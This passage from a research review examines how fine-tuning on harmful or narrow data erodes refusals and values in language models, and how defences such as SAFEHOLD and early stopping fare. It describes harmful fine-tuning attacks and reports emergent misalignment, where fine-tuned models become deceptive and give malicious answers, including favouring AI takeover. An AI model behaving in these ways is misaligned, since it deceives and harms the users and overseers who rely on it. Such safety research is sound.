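| 10⁻⁵ | 80.1% (23%) | 79.4% (26%) | 64.4% (14%) | 59.0% (5%) | 65.6% (18%) |
| 10⁻⁴ | 77.8% (22%) | 80.6% (24%) | 73.2% (22%) | 68.5% (6%) | 65.3% (16%) |
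| 10⁻³ | 79.8% (23%) | 77.5% (26%) | 77.3% (25%) | 78.5% (14%) | 68.8% (20%) |

The columns for Lisa and LDIFS climb over several rows, whereas a defence that only postponed a sudden failure would show a flat column and then a jump. Training with LDIFS needs a learning rate about a hundred times as high to do the damage that undefended training does at 10⁻⁶. LDIFS seems to reduce the effect of each training step, which spreads the damage over a wider range of learning rates without making it more abrupt.

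With LDIFS, ASR also rose gradually as the number of epochs increased. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, it was 61.5% after 5 epochs, 64.9% after 10, 68.5% after 20 and 72.4% after 40. Each doubling of the epochs added 3.4 to 3.9 points.

Lisa's ASR barely changed between one epoch (55.4%) and five (54.8%), then rose to 71.5% after ten. This looks more like a threshold, but accuracy on the maths problems jumped at the same time, from 4.5% to 21.7%. Until then, the model had learned almost nothing from the customer's data, harmful or otherwise.

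Defences can therefore seem to protect safety when they mainly prevent the model from learning. It is fairer to compare runs that learned equally well. At about 14% accuracy on the maths task, the attack success rate was 70.3% without a defence, 64.4% with Lisa and 78.5% with LDIFS, so Lisa helped a little and LDIFS did not help.

Some hardening methods delay the rise in harm. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples after applying two "unlearning" defences, which try to remove the model's harmful knowledge in advance. Harm was lower than in an undefended model at first, but then rose rapidly to the same level. The loss on harmful examples started higher than the undefended model's but fell to the same level after about 400 steps.

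A smooth loss would also produce a delay followed by a rapid rise in harmful answers, so this pattern is not good evidence of a threshold. Unlearning makes harmful answers less probable at the start. In the S-shaped curve derived from a constant push, a lower starting probability lengthens the initial plateau but hardly changes how long the rise takes.

### Models designed to break

Unlearning fails, according to Yi and colleagues, because the model keeps its general ability to learn and can use it to relearn harmful behaviour. Their alternative, CTRAP, tries to make the model useless if someone trains it on harmful data. During safety training, CTRAP computes where one step of harmful fine-tuning would take the weights,

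θ′ = θ − α · ∇ℓ(θ; harmful data)

and then adjusts θ so that a model at θ′ would tend to repeat one fixed word whatever the input. The original model at θ should still work normally.

The intended collapse is progressive. Yi and colleagues report that it develops quickly under purely harmful data, more slowly under mixed data and not at all under benign data. They describe it as a rise in "collapse loss", but they define this loss so that it falls as the fixed word becomes more likely. Their curves may therefore show a different quantity, such as the loss on ordinary text.

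SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, sets a similar trap with gradients. Let gₐ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on benign ones. A harmful fine-tuning step of size η changes the benign loss by about

−η · (gₐ · g_b)

SEAM trains the model so that its gradients for harmful and ordinary answers, gₐ and g_b, point in opposing directions (gₐ · g_b < 0). Each step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at ordinary ones, whereas normally learning one might help a little with the other. SEAM also makes harmful answers less probable before an attack begins, so the attack needs more steps and does more damage to the model.

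Wang and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B for 500 steps. The model's average score on four general tests fell only from 51.6% to 50.8%, and it could still learn benign tasks. They then attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps at a range of learning rates. Weak attacks left harmfulness low, while strong ones destroyed the model's general abilities.

After a strong attack, such a model may have a low ASR because it produces gibberish rather than because it still refuses. A plot of the ASR alone would be flat and wouldn't show the collapse. These methods change how hard it is to remove refusals, but they reveal little about how an ordinary model loses them.

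### Refusing to the end of the answer

SAFEHOLD aims to preserve the refusals themselves. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, designed it for companies that let customers fine-tune models for programming. It uses eight harmful requests with trusted refusals. During fine-tuning, one loss term keeps the first-token probabilities close to the original model's, and another trains the model on the complete refusals.

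Across the models and tests, SAFEHOLD lowered the average ASR by 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning. The defended models refused only 2.7% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and scored 10 points higher on a coding test than the undefended models. SAFEHOLD used only eight refusals against 300 harmful examples, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo still had an ASR of 72.1% with ten refusals against 100 harmful examples. But SAFEHOLD applies its safety terms at every update, so the model trains on its eight refusals far more often than it would in an ordinary mixture.

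Its second part addresses a weakness in methods that limit how much fine-tuning changes the first tokens of a response. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful code data and then tested it on 110 harmful requests. On 83 of them, the model began to refuse and then gave harmful content anyway. This happened on 22 of the 32 requests for which the initial probability of refusing was above 90%.

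Before any harmful fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat never gave a harmful answer after opening with a refusal. After harmful fine-tuning, a model can evidently open with a refusal and still give a harmful answer, so a test that searches for refusal phrases or measures only the first token could show safety as intact when much of it has been lost. Using both parts of SAFEHOLD worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test.

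### Restoring refusals with one example

Refusals can return as quickly as they disappear. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful examples, then trained them for ten epochs (ten gradient steps) on a single refusal of a question about bypassing security checks.

| Model | Original ASR | After harmful fine-tuning | After one refusal example |
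|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked even when the harmful data had included the same question with a harmful answer. The choice of refusal mattered more. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the general refusal about security reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 95.2% to zero, but a refusal specifically about malware left it at 16.4%.

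More harmful training didn't slow the repair. Llama-2-7B-Chat recovered within ten epochs whether it had seen 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. Either an abrupt switch or a gradual process could produce this result. Harmful examples produce smaller gradients once the model complies, so later ones change it little. Refusal examples produce their largest gradients when the model gives refusals a very low probability, so recovery is fastest at the start.

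Zhang and colleagues attribute this efficiency to the structure of the gradient. For each weight matrix, the gradient from a refusal is a matrix, and a few directions account for most of it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 directions hold 92% of its squared size. The directions from one general refusal also overlap strongly with those from a whole set of refusals, so one example can change the weights in much the same way as many would. The overlap is better evidence than the concentration, because the gradient from a single text can't have more independent directions than the text has tokens, so a short example will always look concentrated.

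The repaired models all had lower ASRs than before the harmful training, so training on one refusal did more than undo the damage. It may have made the models refuse more in general. Zhang and colleagues found that the models kept their skill at database queries, maths and summaries, but these tasks contain few requests that merely sound dangerous. A model that had begun to refuse such requests would still score almost as well on these tests.

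Repairing the damage from benign fine-tuning also takes few safety examples. Guo and colleagues found that ten brought the ASR back to zero after full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

### Relearning faster than the first time

Refusing might simply be easy to learn, so neither repair experiment shows that any of the original safety training remained. A better test compares relearning with learning for the first time. Huang and colleagues, who derived the driving and rebound forces, ran this comparison in 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

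The researchers began with pretrained models that had received only brief training on Alpaca. In the first stage, they trained each model for between 128 and 1,024 steps on safe answers to 8,192 requests from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests. In the second, they trained it on unsafe answers until its share of safe answers was within half a percentage point of its starting value. In the third, they trained it on safe answers again. The matching in the second stage kept models from gaining an advantage by starting the third stage slightly safer.

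The models regained safety faster than they had first acquired it, and longer training in the first stage made the recovery faster. Huang and colleagues plot the speeds as curves, averaged over three runs, and give no single ratio. The same pattern appeared when they trained models to write positive or negative film reviews, so it isn't specific to safety.

They attribute the faster recovery to a trace of the first training that does not show up in the safety score. Two models can answer safely equally often but differ in which safe answers they are most likely to give. If one already gives more probability to the answers in the training data, it will learn from them faster. In Gemma-2-2B, the probabilities of safe answers remained raised after harmful fine-tuning, which fits this explanation.

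However, the first and third stages used safe answers from the same source, so the models may have retained the wording and style of those answers rather than a general tendency to refuse. Retraining them on refusals written in a different style would help tell which they retained.

### Suppressed or erased?

Fine-tuning might only suppress the refusal behaviour, so that the weights still produce a signal to refuse but a stronger signal to comply outweighs it. If fine-tuning instead erased the behaviour, the model would have to learn it again from the beginning. Relearning it faster than that is evidence that at least some of the behaviour survives.

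Guo and colleagues looked for signs of refusal that survive fine-tuning inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals, then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. At each layer, they converted the activations into token scores, as if the model had to answer from that layer. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and went higher.

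Their other evidence is weaker. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance. But those activations determine the token scores almost directly, so copying them would restore most of the margin wherever the damage lay.

They also found that starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1%, and took this as a sign that safety knowledge remained. But similar openings also made base models much safer, and those models had no safety training to preserve. Stronger evidence comes from a version of Llama-3.1 that had received only 256 extra safety examples. The opening cut its ASR only from 85.7% to 34.9%, which suggests that more safety behaviour survives when the earlier training was more extensive.

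Knowledge of which requests are harmful also survives. Tian and colleagues could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly using the activations of three models that now complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests. But like Lee and colleagues' probe results, this is weak evidence that any safety training survived.

Partial suppression best explains these results together, although refusals probably recover quickly in part because they are easy to teach. It is also consistent with a gradual loss that looks sudden. If the signal to comply slowly strengthens relative to the signal to refuse, the model can switch from refusing a given request to complying once the signal to comply is stronger, as in the invented example of ten prompts.

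## Whether honesty, values and other behaviours fail together with refusal

An attack success rate (ASR) averages over many kinds of harmful request, and safety training aims to teach more than refusal. A model might start helping with fraud while still refusing to help with violence, or start lying while still refusing both. If these behaviours fail at different times, a sudden drop in one could be part of a longer decline.

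### Some kinds of harm give way first

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning weakened refusals more in some of the eleven HEx-PHI categories than in others. Refusals were consistently among the weakest for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. A single run would be poor evidence of this because the counts are small. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2 gave about 53 answers with the top harm score, an average of fewer than five per category. But the same categories stood out in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2, and with every benign dataset they tried.

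They suggest that the safety training data or the pretraining text covered the categories unevenly. The model would then start complying with requests in different categories at different times, which would make the average curve more gradual.

Openly harmful data also weakens refusals on topics it doesn't mention. *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) trained models with LoRA on ten harmful examples about a single topic and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on other topics. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 2% of harmful requests before training. Ten examples about illegal activity raised its ASR on other topics by 61 percentage points, and two other single-topic sets raised it by 68 and 53 points.

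In one of the three cases, the attack success rate (ASR) rose more on topics outside the training data (68 points) than on all topics together (63 points), so the trained topic was apparently affected less than the others. This difference could be noise, because the full test had only 50 questions. Mixing topics still helped the attack, since ten examples on mixed topics raised the overall ASR by 89 points.

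Damage may spread in this way because models use many of the same weights to write harmful answers of different kinds. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, gave each weight W the score

I = W · ∂ℓ/∂W

where ℓ is the model's loss on harmful answers. Setting W to zero changes this loss by roughly −I, so a negative score marks a weight that helps to produce those answers. They deleted the weights with the most negative scores, sparing any that mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights out of eight billion.

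Deleting weights chosen only from answers about malware also sharply reduced harmful answers involving hate speech and physical harm. Some of these weights normally suppress refusals, so the pruned models refused more questions, including some harmless ones about money. The extra refusals don't explain the whole effect, because deleting the weights also made harmful answers rarer when Orgad and colleagues had disabled the models' ability to refuse.

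### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that complies with a harmful request may no longer recognise the harm, or may recognise it and comply anyway. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared two attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat that produced almost the same harm scores. One fine-tuned the model on ten openly harmful examples, and the other on Qi and colleagues' ten obedient-persona examples. The paper divided refusal into three stages: recognising the harm, opening with a refusal, and completing the refusal without giving harmful content.

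For the first stage, they fitted a probe for harmful requests to the original model's activations and applied it unchanged after each attack, as Lee and colleagues later did. In the original model, harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart from about the 14th of its 32 layers onwards. Fine-tuning on the persona examples left this almost unchanged. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the separation stayed clear in the middle layers but fell sharply beyond the 19th. The upper layers may have lost the information, or fine-tuning may have moved it to a direction that the original probe does not measure.

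For the second stage, they compared the scores that the models gave to possible first tokens.

| Average change in token score | Harmful examples | Persona examples |
|---|---|---|
| Openings typical of a refusal | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| Openings typical of compliance | +4.1 | +3.9 |

If one token's score falls by 7.0 while another's stays the same, the first becomes about 1,100 times less probable relative to the second. A fall of 3.9 makes it about 50 times less probable. Both attacks made compliant openings more likely by similar amounts, but the harmful examples suppressed refusals much more.

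In the third stage, when Leong and colleagues supplied as many as 50 tokens of a refusal, the attacked models still gave unsafe answers about half as often as they did with none. The model trained on the persona examples did worse than the one trained on harmful examples, the opposite of the earlier ranking. Two models can therefore have similar harm scores but different damage, and neither attack simply turned off a single refusal mechanism. The comparison used models that had finished training, so it doesn't show which stage failed first.

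More recent work also separates recognising harm from refusing. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers, with a similar structure in five model families. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights that mattered for writing harmful answers, the models could still largely refuse, detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Deleting the weights that mattered for refusing left the ability to write harmful answers intact.

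The models with deleted weights often refused even to explain or classify a harmful request, so Orgad and colleagues had to prefill the answers to show that the abilities remained. Testing only the models' ordinary answers would have underestimated what they could still recognise.

### Misconduct that nobody asked for

Losing refusals makes a model more willing to help users who want to do harm, whereas emergent misalignment makes it behave badly towards ordinary users. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for.

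Betley and colleagues compared a model that showed broad misconduct, which they call emergent misalignment, with copies of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Those copies had lost their refusals but did not show the same broad misconduct. They concluded that emergent misalignment "is different from unlearning to refuse".

Conversely, a model's values can deteriorate while it continues to refuse. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the GPT-4o experiment and ran a wider set of tests on the resulting model. In this table, higher scores are always better.

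| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Deception test | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Values, from completed sentences | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |

Training on insecure code lowered the refusal rate by less than one percentage point but nearly halved the score on the deception test. A company that tested this model only with harmful requests would have found almost nothing wrong. The model's TruthfulQA score was 12 points lower than the original model's. It was 19.5 points lower than that of the model trained on secure code, because training on secure code improved the score.

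Emergent misalignment also appears in models that had no safety training to lose. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on the misalignment test because of problems in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance, it became about as broadly misaligned as ordinary GPT-4o did. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, models without safety training became more misaligned than safety-trained ones, so safety training may give some protection there.

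Betley and colleagues also saw the effect in base models. When the prompt's format implied that the model was an assistant, 58.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 2.6% after training on secure code. When the prompt presented the model as another user, the figures were 5.6% and 1.6%. The insecure code had apparently changed mainly how the base model answered as an assistant.

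Schreiber and Goldstein suggest instead that emergent misalignment is an erosion of existing alignment. The models that were best aligned at the start lost the most alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60). But their appendix weakens this argument. They define emergent misalignment as the difference between copies of a model trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code, and initial alignment did not predict that difference (r = −0.15), so well-aligned models may lose more alignment under any fine-tuning.

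Refusal and broader values also seem to depend on different weights. Orgad and colleagues identified weights that contribute to emergent misalignment and deleted them before fine-tuning. The models still learned the narrow bad behaviour but generalised it less. Deleting the weights for harmful answers didn't reduce this generalisation.

Broad misconduct may not be a single behaviour either. Orgad and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and weights found with one dataset usually mattered for the others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared less similar data. It found a direction for misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and removed that direction from the activations of a copy trained on bad medical advice. This made the copy more misaligned, whereas removing the copy's own misalignment direction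 made it less misaligned. The advice datasets might share a mechanism that insecure code does not use.

The damage also varied by question. In Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o experiment, the alignment score for "What is your wish?" was 32 points lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code. For a question from someone who has had enough of their husband, the difference was 2 points.

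### Misalignment that comes late

Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of either secure or insecure code. Each run took about 40 gradient steps, and they tested about eight checkpoints per run. Their test had 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and a language model rated the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the copy trained on secure code.

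Only two of the twelve models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned in both of their runs. Three others were misaligned in one run. For each of these seven runs, the table gives the last step at which each score was not significantly lower than the secure-code copy's. "Task learned" is the share of the final skill at writing insecure code that the model had acquired by the step in the second column.

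| Model and run | Last step before values fell | Task learned by then | Last step before truthfulness fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 8 | 93.3% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 8 | 100.0% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 36 | 98.5% | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 24 | 96.6% | no significant fall |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 12 | 75.1% | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 32 | 100.0% | no significant fall |
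| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 28 | 87.2% | 32 |

In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the gap between the two copies stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. By step 8 the model had learned 93.3% of the task, so stopping there could keep most of the skill without the misconduct. In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided the effect with at least 90% of the task learned. OpenAI's service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints in the same way, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. This reduced the gap in values by 76.5% and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

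The plateau before step 8 doesn't prove there was a threshold, since an S-shaped curve also starts out nearly flat. The checkpoints were also several steps apart, a long gap when most of the task takes only eight steps to learn.

### What "safe" means here

Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if the difference between the two copies has a p-value of at least 0.05. But a test can miss a real difference, especially when the sample is small. Suppose the ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With 720 ratings per copy, a checkpoint would count as safe if the copies' average ratings differed by less than about 0.26 points. With 72 ratings per copy, the cutoff would be about 0.82 points, so the same model could look safe for longer just because it had fewer ratings.

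Noise affects their results as well. In its first run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended training with a gap of 1.34 points, but the p-value was 0.205, so the run counts as unaffected. The first Qwen3-235B run counts as misaligned with a smaller gap of 1.02 points. They also searched backwards from the end of training for a safe checkpoint and stopped at the first one without a significant difference, so a non-significant result by chance late in the run could make the onset seem later than it was.

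A safe checkpoint may also contain misalignment that ordinary questions don't reveal. Schreiber and Goldstein gave models from safe checkpoints system prompts designed to provoke misconduct, such as instructions to be evil. Early-stopped Qwen3-235B then gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained copy and 21% to 27% for the secure-code copy. Most of the increase over the secure-code copy had therefore happened by the safe checkpoint.

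In DeepSeek-V3.1, by contrast, early stopping seems to have prevented much of the damage. Under the "evil" prompt, 45% of the early-stopped model's answers were misaligned, compared with 36% for the secure-code copy and 74% for the fully trained copy. But the secure-code copy was an imperfect standard of safety, because 22% of its answers were misaligned even without a provocative prompt.

Early stopping also worked much less well with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned. Measured by the fall in training loss, none had a safe checkpoint 90% or more of the way through training, and the last safe checkpoint came at 39% on average. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the similarity between the training data and the test, since both involve harm to people. A model can learn to write insecure code without changing what it says about violence, but it is harder to teach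 it to endanger patients without also changing its answers about human safety.

### Does honesty fail first?

Truthfulness and broader values often failed separately in the open models. Training on insecure code significantly lowered truthfulness in 13 runs and values in 7, but both in only 5. Schreiber and Goldstein propose that behaviours close to the training task fail first. On their account, truthfulness should fail early because writing insecure code without saying so is a form of deception.

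The five runs that affected both truthfulness and values don't support a fixed order. Truthfulness outlasted values in three of them, and the two had the same last safe step in another. In the fifth, the second run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, truthfulness failed after step 3, while values showed no significant change until after step 36. The two tests may differ in sensitivity, so small differences in timing are unreliable, but a gap of 33 steps in a 40-step run is hard to explain that way.

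An experiment that tested the model more often did find that one form of dishonesty came first. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in a workshop paper also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data. They did six runs, using a correct, a mildly misaligned and a strongly misaligned version of each kind of data. They tested the model every two steps, and a language model scored its answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for malice.

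Slides by Park and colleagues show that, with the misaligned medical data, hallucination rose from step 2 and malicious behaviour from steps 14 to 16, a gap of six or seven checkpoints. They also put the delay at 18 to 22 checkpoints, which might refer to a later point on the curves than the onset. They propose using hallucination as an early warning, but in either case malicious behaviour appeared within the first 4% of training, so a company would have little time to act.

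With the mathematical data, hallucination rose above 60 but malice stayed below 1. Hallucination alone was therefore a poor predictor of malice, and a company that stopped training whenever hallucination rose would sometimes stop when malice was still low.

Park and colleagues suggest that malice takes longer to appear because the model must overcome its safety training, while pretrained models already make things up. A simpler explanation is that wrong medical answers are themselves made-up facts, so the hallucination test measures something close to the training task, while malice is a generalisation from it. This would also explain why training on wrong mathematics led to hallucination but not to malice. The model also became less coherent during medical training, which may have affected both scores.

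These experiments track honesty and malice but not refusal. Finding out whether all three fail together under ordinary harmful fine-tuning would require testing them at the same checkpoints of one run.

### Can a different schedule avoid it?

Early stopping cuts a normal training run short. Another possibility is to change the course of training so that the model learns the task equally well with less misconduct. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to do this by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They tried 29 learning-rate schedules, according to the conference abstract, and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

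The differences seemed large at first. On the 24 questions from earlier work, the biggest advantage of this kind was 16 to 17 points out of 100. It shrank as more questions were added, to only 1.5 to 4.1 points on sets of 200 to 320 questions. The model had answered each of the 24 questions 100 times, so the problem was too few questions rather than too few answers. Across the schedules, a lower training loss generally went with worse alignment, most clearly on a set of 320 questions about harm.

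This seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models could learn most of a task before their values changed, but the two studies tested different things. Zhang and colleagues tested whether misconduct can be avoided without raising training loss, while Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether it can be avoided by giving up a little skill. A checkpoint from early in a run usually has a higher training loss than the final model, so Zhang and colleagues' comparison would not count such a checkpoint as a success, however well aligned it was.

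Skill and training loss also measure progress differently. A model's skill at writing insecure code can stop improving while its loss on the training examples is still falling, because the model keeps becoming more confident and matching the examples' wording more closely. Misconduct could then grow along with this later fall in loss. In their medical experiments, Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress by the loss and could not separate it from misconduct either.

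The choice of data also matters, because financial and medical advice are close to what the alignment tests measure, while insecure code is not. Zhang and colleagues tried their schedules on only one model and one dataset, and they acknowledge in their slides that the schedules may not have led to meaningfully different solutions. Early stopping therefore looks useful for narrow technical tasks with large models, but these studies give little reason to rely on it when the training data itself endangers people.

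Evidence that overtraining causes misalignment is also mixed. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) limited misalignment for one epoch by restraining some of a model's internal features during fine-tuning, but the misalignment returned when training continued. However, Betley and colleagues found that training for several epochs did not increase misalignment.

### Gradual or abrupt onset

Researchers disagree about whether emergent misalignment begins abruptly inside the model. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* cites an experiment by Turner and colleagues (2025) with rank-1 LoRA, the smallest version of that fine-tuning method. The direction for misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps, which Turner and colleagues call a phase transition.

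*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) looked for such a transition and found none that reliably predicted when misconduct would begin. Gradients and weight directions sometimes changed suddenly, but not consistently at the same time as the behaviour. The model's internal state drifted back and forth throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. A few aligned examples appeared to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but this depended on superficial features of the data. After evening out these features, the experimenters could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

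Token probabilities show the onset of misalignment more directly. Betley and colleagues tracked how likely a model was to choose "AI should take over humanity" over "AI should help humanity", and how likely it was to wish for the torture of its enemies. They concluded that misalignment emerges gradually during training. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that activity in a feature they call a "toxic persona" could sometimes be used to detect misalignment before it appeared in the model's sampled answers.

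Both results are consistent with the provoked answers from Qwen3-235B, whose values had already shifted at a checkpoint that looked safe. They suggest that some apparently late or sudden failures begin as changes that ordinary tests do not detect. The rank-1 result may still be correct for its setting, since an adapter that learns only one direction leaves less room for different parts of the behaviour to change at different times.
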